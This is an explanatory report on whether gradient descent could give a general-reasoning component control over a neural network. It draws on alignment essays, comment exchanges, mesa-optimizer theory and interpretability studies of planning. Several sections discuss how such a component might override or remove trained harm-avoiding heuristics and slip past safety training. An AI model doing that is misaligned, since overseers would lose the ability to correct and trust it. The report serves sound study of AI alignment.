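# Whether gradient descent could put a general-reasoning component in control of a neural network

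## The question and where it comes from

Neural networks get their behaviour from training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Nearly all of them learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about what this process might eventually produce. Some expect a large network to develop a part that can reason about any problem, and expect further training to enlarge that part's role until it controls the rest of the network. Others think gradient descent has no way to give one part that much control, at least in the networks people use today.

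The dispute goes back to a May 2023 essay and an exchange in its comments. Both are written for readers who know something about how neural networks are trained.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The model writes a paragraph by making one forward pass per token, using the same weights each time and adding each new token to the input for the next pass.

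Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is. This is the loss, a single number that falls as the output improves. Take a network with one weight, *w*, that multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the wanted output is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the network returns 2. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, and here it is −16: a small increase in *w* lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope,

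new *w* = old *w* − (step size × gradient),

and with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises from 1 to 1.8. The network now returns 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. A real model does the same for billions of weights at once, with the loss averaged over a random batch of examples, which is why the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. It cannot make a change that raises the loss now for the sake of lowering it a thousand steps later. It also has no term for the parts of a network or their rank. A weight moves if moving it would lower the loss on the current batch, and it stays where it is if the slope is zero. A separate training program calculates and applies each step. The running network does not change its own weights, and after training ends they stay fixed until the developers train it again.

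Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In next-token training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Every token supplies a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own text, such as a whole attempt at a mathematics problem, and receives a score for the result, called a reward. The gradient step then makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. One reward may cover thousands of tokens, and it is impossible to identify from the reward alone which of them contributed to the result. Reinforcement learning therefore favours whatever sequence of choices led to the result, including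 any planning.

### Many computations in one network

Gradient descent can train different weights in a network to do different jobs. A single job may be spread over many layers and share weights with other jobs. In this report, a component is any part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation, even if that part is spread across the network.

A walk to work illustrates the kinds of component at issue. After a few months, the walker turns left at the bakery without thinking about it. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that links a situation to an action without working out why the action succeeds. The walker also has a world-model, a representation of how the surroundings are and how they change. Here it is a rough mental map of where the river runs, which streets cross it and when the market blocks the square. One morning the bridge is closed. Turning left at the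 bakery now leads to a barrier, and the map alone does not choose another route. The walker has to use the map to work out a new way to reach the goal. The hypothesised general-intelligence component (the "general component" for short) would do this for any goal and for anything the world-model can represent.

In the May 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis used an example to describe how a language model might manage without a general-reasoning component. A model given the line "vulpnftj = -1" and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable name. He suggested that the network has something like a ready-made slot for variable names, which the prompt fills in. He imagined broader modules above it with their own slots, first for solving an arithmetic equation, then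 for solving any kind of equation, then for mathematical reasoning in general, with similar trees for physics or literary analysis. Such a model adapts to each prompt, but only in ways that training has already set up, and it cannot make new modules for itself.

The tree is Ruthenis's conjecture and isn't based on looking inside a model. He also thought the language models of spring 2023 were of this kind, because their ideas seemed stale to him. Those models are now several generations old, and he admitted at the time that no available test could confirm his impression. His argument about what training might do later does not depend on it.

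### The essay and the exchange beneath it

The central thesis of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* is that general intelligence is binary. A system either has the machinery for it or lacks it, much as a computing system either can or cannot run every possible program. The present question comes from a caveat Ruthenis added, that the machinery could be complete before it made much visible difference. He pointed out that modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached their present size.

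He listed several ways in which a newly formed general component might be held back. It might have little computation available, the network might rarely use it, or the system as a whole might be bad at directing it. Heuristics might also override it, as instinct often overrides a person's considered decision. In such a network, the specialised heuristics would still determine almost everything and the general component's contribution would be what he called "a rounding error", though it would later become dominant.

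Ruthenis considered this weak start optimistic. In a footnote, he wrote that he expected the component to be fairly powerful from the beginning, possibly because it would grow out of an earlier planning module that already had plenty of working memory and authority. He assumed the slower path to show that his conclusions held even in that case.

The essay did not describe how a weak component would become dominant, but the issue came up in the comments. A commenter asked why an artificial system that had just acquired general intelligence would not be like a human, who also has it but cannot take over the world. Ruthenis answered that humans are held back by the brain's limited computing power and by conscious reasoning's lack of full write access to instinct. A person cannot, for example, rewrite their reflexes just by deciding to. The commenter replied that a weak artificial system would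 be in the same position, because models of the day could not obtain more computing power on their own or run gradient descent on their own weights.

Ruthenis then explained what he had in mind. The component would not have to seize anything. Its developers, unable to tell a weak general system from a very good collection of heuristics, would go on training it until SGD "gives the GI component more compute and privileges over the rest of the model", for instance a better ability to rewrite the model's instincts. ("GI" stands for general intelligence.)

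The commenter could not see how SGD would do that with present architectures and training methods, and guessed at what Ruthenis might mean. The commenter called one of these guesses, in which the network uses the text it writes to steer its own later passes, "super exotic". Ruthenis conceded much of the point. He expected that a generally intelligent system would need some ability to reprogram itself while running, and so would probably not be a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models at the time. If transformers did turn out to be enough, which he thought unlikely, he would expect them to involve something about as exotic as the commenter's guess.

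So Ruthenis and the commenter disagreed less than the start of their exchange suggests. Neither described an ordinary route by which gradient descent would give one part of a 2023 transformer the power to rewrite the others. The commenter ended by saying that Ruthenis's position no longer seemed inconsistent, though it still seemed wrong, and attributed the remaining disagreement to the binary thesis. The commenter also suggested that anyone who held Ruthenis's view should work out which changes to architecture are dangerous, such as allowing reprogramming at run time, and perhaps avoid those designs. Ruthenis agreed that this was worth pursuing.

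### Three claims that can fail separately

Ruthenis makes three claims that together sound like one continuous development, but evidence for one may give little support to the others.

The first is that a general component forms at all. Ruthenis compared the process to grokking, in which a network that has long only memorised its training examples abruptly becomes good at new ones, because the machinery for a general solution has been growing unseen. In the comments he guessed that the component would arise once a network had enough heuristics and concepts, when some existing part, such as a planner or whatever settles conflicts between heuristics, turned out to be usable for reasoning of any kind. He left the mechanism vague, partly because he thought publishing the specifics might be unwise. A commenter, cfoster0, doubted that there was any such component left to form, and argued that logic,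 planning, strategic games, language and art had each once seemed to need a core of general intelligence but had turned out to be achievable with more ordinary techniques. On that view, accumulated language and culture explain most of the difference between humans and other animals, without the need for a special algorithm.

The next claim is that training strengthens the component once it exists. A general reasoner could help on many tasks, and gradient descent keeps what lowers the loss. But the network already has heuristics, and on familiar tasks they may leave little error for anything else to remove. Strengthening can also mean that the component does more computation, is used more often, or is overridden by heuristics less often, and training might cause one of these changes without the others. The claim matters less if the component is powerful from the outset, as Ruthenis says in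 a footnote, but then it would still need to be explained how the earlier planning module gained its authority.

The last claim is that a strong component gains control. A component has influence to the extent that altering or removing it changes the network's output. Control is narrower and means power over other components, such as winning conflicts with them, setting their goals or changing them. A component could have a lot of influence and little control, as Ruthenis's own example of general intelligence, human reasoning, shows. People can reason well enough to design aircraft and prove theorems, yet someone with a fear of spiders cannot get rid of it by deciding to. Exposure therapy can weaken the fear, but it works slowly and from the outside, by arranging experiences. If reasoning that strong has only partial access to the machinery around it, then usefulness alone does not give a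 component access, and the structure of the system has to allow it. Control is therefore the hardest of the three claims to establish for a network whose weights stay fixed while it runs, and it is the one the commenter objected to.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the practical work on making AI systems safe consists of training them to behave well and then checking that they do. If heuristics produce the behaviour, this training shapes the heuristics, for example by strengthening one that rejects plans which would hurt people. Ruthenis argued that such a heuristic would detect harm only in the forms that appeared in training. A general component that developed new ways of thinking about the world could arrive at harmful plans that did not trigger the heuristic. With enough control, the component could also remove it. He thought the outcome would depend on how the component interpreted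 the heuristics it had inherited. Good behaviour might survive, since people who reflect on their values often keep them, but even a very strong heuristic in favour of human welfare was not guaranteed to last.

The same reasoning casts doubt on experiments with networks in which the general component exists but does very little. Heuristics produce nearly all of such a network's behaviour, so the methods that improve its behaviour most will be those that work on heuristics, and a method aimed at the general component will look like wasted effort. Researchers would then refine the wrong tools until the general component took control. Ruthenis considered monitoring a network's internals throughout training and stopping as soon as a general component appeared, so that people could study it while it was weak. He thought this might form part of a workable plan, but it would need far better tools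 for reading networks than existed in 2023, and the change might come too fast for occasional checks to catch.

If any of the three claims is false, much of this worry no longer applies. If no separate component forms, or if one forms but remains one contributor among many, then the parts that training shapes today will also produce later behaviour, and lessons from current systems should carry over reasonably well. The commenter who questioned the mechanism held a similar view, namely that general capability grows out of fairly continuous trends, that present language models may already have it, and that researchers can keep learning from their mistakes as systems improve.

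Another reader complained that the essay rested on blog posts which rested on other blog posts. Ruthenis replied that his evidence was human thought and behaviour, but acknowledged that he had not collected studies to support it. Facts about people can make it plausible that general reasoning exists and is useful, but whether gradient descent would put it in control of a network depends on how networks store what they learn and what a gradient step can change. The 2023 exchange contained intuitions about these two points but no measurements.

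## What a general-intelligence component would be

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis described a general-intelligence component in several ways, including as the ability to cope with any environment and as a generator of new heuristics. Nine months earlier, another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, had published a post with a narrower description that is easier to check against a particular program.

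### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His example was a man whose work over a couple of years had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The man did most of these jobs decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have relied on practised responses to each. Search is only the planning part of such work, which also requires the ability to gather information, keep the world-model up to date and carry out the plan.

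Wentworth wrote the post because many people heard "search" and pictured a program that lists complete plans and throws out the bad ones. He thought people instead plan by working on small subproblems, and that solving each one rules out many plans at once. For example, someone who needs groceries might have a dozen shops around town but few free slots in their calendar, so they look for a slot first and leave the choice of shop for later. Frozen food has to get home quickly, which favours a slot at the end of the day. They can then use the shop nearest their last appointment.

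Looking only at the calendar is an example of problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, dropping the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the planner can use the length of that line to choose which corridors to try first. Relaxation works for both shopping and mazes, so a system that can do it can produce heuristics for unfamiliar kinds of problems. Wentworth added that heuristics tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, finding a free slot first helps a person who is short of time plan meetings, holidays and trips to the cinema.

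Ruthenis gave the idea a more formal shape in *Value Formation* (2022). He treated the world-model as a web of linked quantities and general-purpose search as a function with two inputs:

actions = search(world-model, target values).

The target values specify which quantities should change, and to what. For the shopper, one target might be milk in the fridge by this evening. The function returns the actions that bring those quantities as close to their targets as possible. A heuristic, in the same notation, has one input:

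actions = heuristic(part of the world-model).

A habit doesn't take a goal as an input. If a shopper gives up milk, the search needs only a new target, but a habit of turning into the shop after work persists until something retrains it. The search plans using a model of the world, so errors in the model lead to bad plans. It also does nothing until another part supplies a target, so what directs the search remains an open question.

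### Mesa-optimizers, world-models and stores of heuristics

The best-known term in this area is mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that fits this description. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal process rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing and the cap itself does no searching.

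The general component is part of a network and has to accept many goals. A mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warned readers not to mistake it for a subsystem or an agent inside the network. It also need not accept many goals. For example, a network that can search only for the shortest path to a red door is a mesa-optimizer without general-purpose search. Textbooks still teach the 2019 argument. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it as applying to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

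The search takes a world-model as an input, and the theoretical case that capable systems need a world-model is stronger than the case that they need a planner. Jonathan Richens of Google DeepMind and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is competent enough and can observe its environment fully, one can work out from its choices alone how the environment changes in response to actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a small average shortfall from the best possible performance instead of competence at every goal. Nayebi offers the agent bets on whether an action will have a certain result in more than *k* of *n* attempts. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse side 4 per cent of the time wins with probability 0.776, which is 3 per cent below the best possible rate. A small shortfall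 therefore means few wrong bets. As *k* varies, the point at which the agent switches sides gives an estimate of how often the action has that result.

This does not show that the agent plans. A huge table listing the right side of every bet would pass the same test, though nothing in it takes a goal and works out what to do. So finding a world-model in a network is not evidence of a general component that uses it.

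General-purpose search is hardest to distinguish from a large store of heuristics. Ruthenis's imagined tree of modules with slots could handle almost any problem people think to pose. In the comments, Ruthenis even accepted that training ever larger models on ever more varied problems would produce general intelligence in the limit. He likened this to listing every possible question with its answer, and suspected that the demand for data and computation would become unmanageable first. The difference would show only on a problem the heuristics don't cover, and nobody knows how to measure their coverage. Even a newly invented board game may fall within it if the game is a blend of two old ones.

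### Four test cases

A pocket calculator can do an endless variety of sums, but it is not a general-purpose search because it can do nothing else. Ruthenis pointed out that none of the states it can enter amounts to having learned a new subject.

Matrix inversion is a less clear case. Statisticians use it to fit a straight line to scattered points. A fixed formula gives the line with the smallest total squared error, without evaluating any other line. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, worried that the definition included this. He preferred to call the formula a powerful heuristic and to reserve "search" for a process that weighs proposals. On his account, the weighing happens when someone recognises a problem that suits the formula, checks that it has few enough dimensions for inversion to be practical, and decides to use it.

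Ivan Vendrov had made a similar complaint under his own post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), about a textbook procedure for solving linear equations. Wentworth responded to the charge that his definition was too broad by saying that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out matrix inversion, but the exclusion depends entirely on the words "fairly broad range", and he gave no measure of how broad the range must be.

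A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. For each place reached so far, the program adds the distance already travelled to the straight-line distance remaining, and it explores next from the place with the smallest total. If one town is 100 km from the start and 300 km from the destination, and another is 150 km from the start and 200 km from the destination, it continues from the second town, because 350 is less than 400. A* accepts any start and end, and it solves subproblems on the way, such as the route from Los Angeles to Sacramento when the destination is Seattle. Its straight-line heuristic comes from relaxation. It lacks breadth, because its goals are all destinations and someone has to supply the map. The same procedure can plan many other things once someone has described them as a map of situations and moves, so most of what would make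 A* general is the ability to produce that description.

Ruthenis described a case that he thought clearly involved general intelligence. A person loses all memory of noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. He expected the person to win easily. Imaginary practice games would help, but he thought the person would first work something out from the rules themselves, for example that the centre is a good square because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and the middle of each side on two. The person would then have derived a heuristic from a description of the game, without any practice or reward.

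Training could produce the same heuristic. Hubinger and colleagues used this game as an example of a task that needs no mesa-optimizer, since a few simple rules give perfect play. A trained network and Ruthenis's player might make identical moves, so an observer couldn't tell from their play that they got the rule in different ways.

### Is generality all or nothing?

A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Ruthenis modelled his binary view on this property, which a system can gain in one small step. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he divided general intelligence into two abilities: building a model of any structure that mathematics can describe, however unfamiliar, and running a planning algorithm that can use any such model as soon as it exists. In his account, an animal learns the concept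 of a new fruit and whether to eat it at the same moment, by tasting it, whereas a person can plan for a new game as soon as they hear it described. He held that the planning algorithm is all-or-nothing because the modelling ability is.

That inheritance is doubtful, because skill at planning over structures can vary even if the power to represent any structure is all or nothing. Wentworth required general-purpose search to solve a broad range of problems, and how broad can vary. He did not require it to solve every problem, which would take an impossible amount of computation.

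The main objector, cfoster0, argued that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Computers with a single instruction meet it, and so does Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to their neighbours. Once a system is Turing-complete, progress comes from more memory and better programs. If thinking is similar, neural networks of around 1995 may already have passed the equivalent threshold. Ruthenis answered that if a simple algorithm were useful at that scale, people would have found it by hand and would be using it in every calculator and sorting program. He thought it was useful only in combination with a rich world-model and many heuristics. But cfoster0 had not assumed that it was efficient, and pointed to AIXI, a theoretical design that plans with every computable model of its surroundings. AIXI is about as general as a planner can be, yet cfoster0 knew of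 no practical version that had improved results as much as other advances had. If a system can be general while being so simple or so inefficient, its generality predicts little about what it can do.

A different objection accepts that there is a threshold but disputes that there is a sudden jump at it. The commenter who had asked how SGD could transfer control agreed that universality might be binary, but expected it to arrive when something gradual, such as the complexity and generality of a network's heuristics, passed a certain level. Another commenter on the essay compared this to the sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + …, which equals *a*/(1 − *r*). The sum is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* at 0.8 and 10*a* at 0.9, so it is already rising steeply before *r* reaches the threshold of 1, where the sum starts to grow without limit.

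Ruthenis replied that crossing the threshold changes how a system improves. Until then, experiments or a training signal must refine its heuristics for each new field. Afterwards, it can build new concepts on top of its own earlier ones. The commenter who had granted the threshold saw no reason why this feedback should be much stronger than existing kinds, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. Ruthenis expected it to be faster because thinking is faster than experimenting, and he gave protein folding as an example of a problem where the available data already allowed for better methods. But by his own description, narrow AI systems made that advance, so the example supports his claim that existing data can be put to better use, but not his claim about what kind of system that takes.

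The remaining objection is that accumulated knowledge explains the abilities Ruthenis credited to the algorithm. cfoster0 thought other animals might use much the same planning and learning processes as humans but have poorer material to apply them to. The noughts-and-crosses player needs language to learn the rules, so an animal with an identical planner could not play. Ruthenis countered that language would be useless to a mind that could not plan with newly made concepts, so the algorithm was also necessary. cfoster0 cited the language models of 2023 as fluent systems with no universal planner, but Ruthenis denied that those models had language in the relevant sense. The exchange ended with Ruthenis suggesting that only mathematical frameworks and experiments would help them make further progress. Comparing people with animals is unlikely to settle the question, because people have both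 the human brain and human culture.

The idea of a general component doesn't require generality to be all or nothing. Training could strengthen a moderately general planner just as well. The objection about knowledge is more serious for the wider argument. If most of the benefit comes from what a system knows, enlarging its planner will reduce error only slightly, and gradient descent will mostly add knowledge.

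### Would gradient descent build one?

Hubinger and colleagues treated this as a question about the division of labour. Training can prepare good responses in advance, or it can produce a network that works out a response when a problem arrives. They measured both kinds of work in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of remaining options. Let *P* be the work that training can do in total, *N* the number of different situations, and *x* the work that the network does for itself in each one. Building a network capable of *x* costs training *f*(*x*). Training has to spread what is left over all *N* situations, while the network can put its whole effort into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

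(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*,

and training favours the value of *x* that makes this largest. To see the effect, take *P* = 100 and let the cost be *x*², an arbitrary choice. With two situations, the best *x* is 1, and each situation receives 50.5 bits, compared with 50 if the network does no searching. With 20 situations, the best *x* is 10, and each receives 10 bits, compared with 5. Search is hardly worth having in the narrow case and doubles the total in the varied one.

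Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model. Its most important simplification is the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, which leaves out heuristics that carry over between situations, like the shopper's habit of finding a free slot first. When heuristics carry over well, *N* is effectively small, even if the tasks look varied.

Their other main argument was about compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short way of encoding complicated behaviour. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so they suggested that a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve all of them.

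Hubinger and colleagues also listed conditions that could prevent this. The network may lack the capacity to represent a search procedure. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach one through changes that nearly all reduce the loss, since a half-built search procedure may be useless. Pressure to answer quickly favours prepared responses, while memory that carries intermediate results forward favours search by allowing more time. They judged that finely tuned heuristics generally worked better than search for many systems of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in operation.

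Vendrov went further in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He wrote that the compression argument relies on a measure of simplicity that ignores running time. By that measure, the simplest way to sort a list is probably to shuffle it at random until it is in order. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a calculation of fixed size. His example had 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If the network uses operations to compare candidates, it has fewer left to compute a better answer directly. He thought gradient descent might well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics instead. He made an exception for tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which offer few shortcuts.

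The disagreement with Wentworth was partly about words. Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating candidates, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluated. Wentworth's shopper hardly searches in that sense. Wentworth agreed that enumerating plans is wasteful, but argued in a post that the objection does not apply to efficient search. Relaxation can supply guidance on new problems, so a compact procedure need not be slow. Subproblems have goals too, so a procedure that accepts any goal can work on its own subproblems, as when a route-finder for Seattle also finds the way to Sacramento. One reusable procedure then takes less space than many fixed ones. The argument from reuse matters most for a general component, because it favours a search that takes its goal as an input over one with the goal built in.

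Commenting on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called heuristic generators a strong argument and said he now thought it substantially more likely that trained networks contain something like A*. But he thought the point about subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step. In a transformer, each layer normally has its own weights, so a later layer can't use a procedure learned in an earlier one unless training builds it again there.

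Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. He believed that networks generalise because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the sum of the squared weights low, which is not the same as having a short description. If training favoured short descriptions, he reasoned, people should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100. He put the practical limit at a factor of about two, without giving a source. Lucius Bushnaq replied that being able to discard half the weights would already be a large effect. He also described unfinished mathematics linking fewer independent features to broader regions of low loss, which might connect the two kinds of simplicity. Vendrov said that such a link would be directly relevant to his view.

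Ruthenis argued, in a point Wentworth admitted having missed, that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that this creates direct pressure for generality when failure is fatal. Training on examples that never repeat creates similar pressure. But a new example is not always a new kind of problem, and existing heuristics may already handle it.

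### Planning as a set of heuristics

Each of the shopper's moves (checking the scarcest resource first, breaking a long job into stages, reusing a solution that worked before) could be a separate learned rule, rather than part of the single search procedure that all these arguments describe. Planning would then be a set of reusable heuristics, which a network could acquire one at a time, each because it lowered the loss on some group of tasks. Bushnaq's comments on Wentworth's post suggest that few might be needed, since he regarded both relaxation and the reuse of stored solutions as cases of looking for an easier related problem. cfoster0 accepted that widely useful strategies exist, such as trial and error and the scientific method, but thought that most improvement comes from the particular knowledge people gather by following them.

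One difficulty for this view is that if a problem is unfamiliar enough, no rule in a fixed set will apply to it. Leon Lang, another commenter on the post, distinguished ordinary heuristics, which turn a problem into a solution or another problem, from relaxation, which turns a problem into a new heuristic. A set of planning rules would need at least one rule of that more powerful kind. Lang also doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, because a planner needs some idea of how problems divide up before it can tell which constraints to drop. That idea might itself be a large body of learned knowledge, in which case even Wentworth's procedure would depend on something much less compact than the procedure appears to be.

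A collection of rules might also be an early stage of a single planner. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis sketched how a planning agent could develop step by step from a set of heuristics, and warned that much of the sketch was probably wrong.

If a network uses one procedure to plan for every goal, disabling that procedure should impair its planning of recipes, chess moves and computer programs alike. If it plans with a set of separate rules, disabling some of them should impair some kinds of planning more than others, and training could improve the network's planning for a long time without giving any single part a larger role.

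## Evidence of planning and shared reasoning inside trained networks

In 2023, Ruthenis and his critics argued mostly from thought experiments. Researchers in a field called interpretability have since looked for planning inside trained networks, including networks that solve puzzles, a chess program and commercial language models.

Most of these studies combine two methods, probing and intervention. As a network runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train separately to predict something from those numbers, such as where a game-playing agent will go next. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

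### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying memory from one run to the next. Its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure.

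Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. They trained probes to predict both directions from that square's activations, and these did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the activation probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive runs through the layers, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked.

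To test whether these internal routes guide the player, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the activation pattern for "never step here" along the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent when the patterns came from untrained probes. When they altered a box's planned route instead, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

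Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on much harder levels. Their probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. But when they altered the planned direction of a box, the box moved the new way in only 49.3 per cent of cases. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked. Altering the player's planned path worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, so the near-perfect result that Bush and colleagues obtained for paths on simple levels does not carry over to these harder ones. Once the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

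The two teams describe the planning differently. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no activations that encoded the value of a plan, and the levels that needed the most thinking time were not the ones on which A* examines the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network holds one plan and keeps improving it. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend several routes at once and drop bad ones, and compared this to a parallel search from both ends.

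Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search does not require comparing complete plans, so the network could satisfy that part of it on either account. But the network lacks the breadth he asked for, because its goal is always to get boxes onto targets and it has no input for specifying another. Within the game, its procedure does work beyond the conditions it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which could handle only one board size, and the rest of the network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions.

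### Idle moves that buy time

Networks of this design solve more levels when forced to wait before the first move, because each step of waiting gives them three more runs through their layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network had also learned to wait on its own. It had no action for standing still, so it sometimes moved the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box.

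Each step subtracts 0.1 points from the score, and finishing a level adds 10. Walking in a four-step loop therefore loses 0.4 points, but it raises the expected score if the extra computation increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

The researchers collected 13,702 loops. Most began within the first five moves, when a mistake is most likely to ruin the level. They scored the network's plan by how well it matched the network's later moves. At the start of a loop the plan scored 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at the same point in other episodes, and it then improved about 60 per cent faster per step than it did outside loops. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a pause of equal length, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 moves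 in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new versions of the network with an extra action for standing still, which was penalized less than moving. Those versions stood still for many of the steps they would otherwise have spent in loops.

Some loops may be accidents, but most seem to serve planning. Ruthenis predicted that training would give a useful planner more computation, and this is a small, well-documented case of that. Reinforcement learning did this by rewarding behaviour that left more time for planning. The planner gained no control over the network's other parts, and the weights stayed fixed throughout each game.

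Both teams also tracked how the planning developed during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes read more accurately also solved more additional levels when given time to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels their network solved with eight steps of waiting than with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew a little until 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank.

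If the planner's role kept expanding, one would expect a different curve. But the measure is imperfect, because a network that has learned to pause when it needs to will gain less from an imposed pause, even if it relies on planning as much as before. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network had developed better heuristics for when to pause for more computation.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

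Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves, but the network can also propose a move by itself in a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers later moves when it does this. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play whose first move is hard to find without thinking ahead. They then used activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. Patching the activations at squares where later moves of the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the move the network proposed for the current position.

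They followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compared alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead. How far it looked ahead, and in what way, varied greatly between positions.

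A network can have a look-ahead mechanism without acting on its result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on puzzles whose solution the chess-playing network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It concluded that learned priors had overridden look-ahead. Ruthenis's weak general component would be overridden in much the same way.

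This planner is also specific to one game. It is unknown how much of the network's play depends on it, because Jenner and colleagues picked positions where look-ahead was likely. They also warned that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. Because they tested a finished network, their results cannot show whether it came to rely more or less on look-ahead, relative to heuristics, during training.

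### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Language models are a harder case, because their training rewards them for predicting one token at a time. A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and only then looking for a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such lines. The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, which released Haiku, a small model, in October 2024.

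Researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of a model. The substitute contains 30 million features, many of which become active for a recognisable concept such as a word or a rhyme. The researchers used it to trace which features influenced an output, then checked the results by altering the corresponding activations in the original model.

In one example, the first line was about a man grabbing a carrot, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added "green", a planned ending from another poem, the ending changed only if they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended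 its line with the word they had injected 70 per cent of the time.

The model therefore chose a target and wrote towards it, which is planning on a small scale. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model does not always plan. They also said their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are a biased selection of successes.

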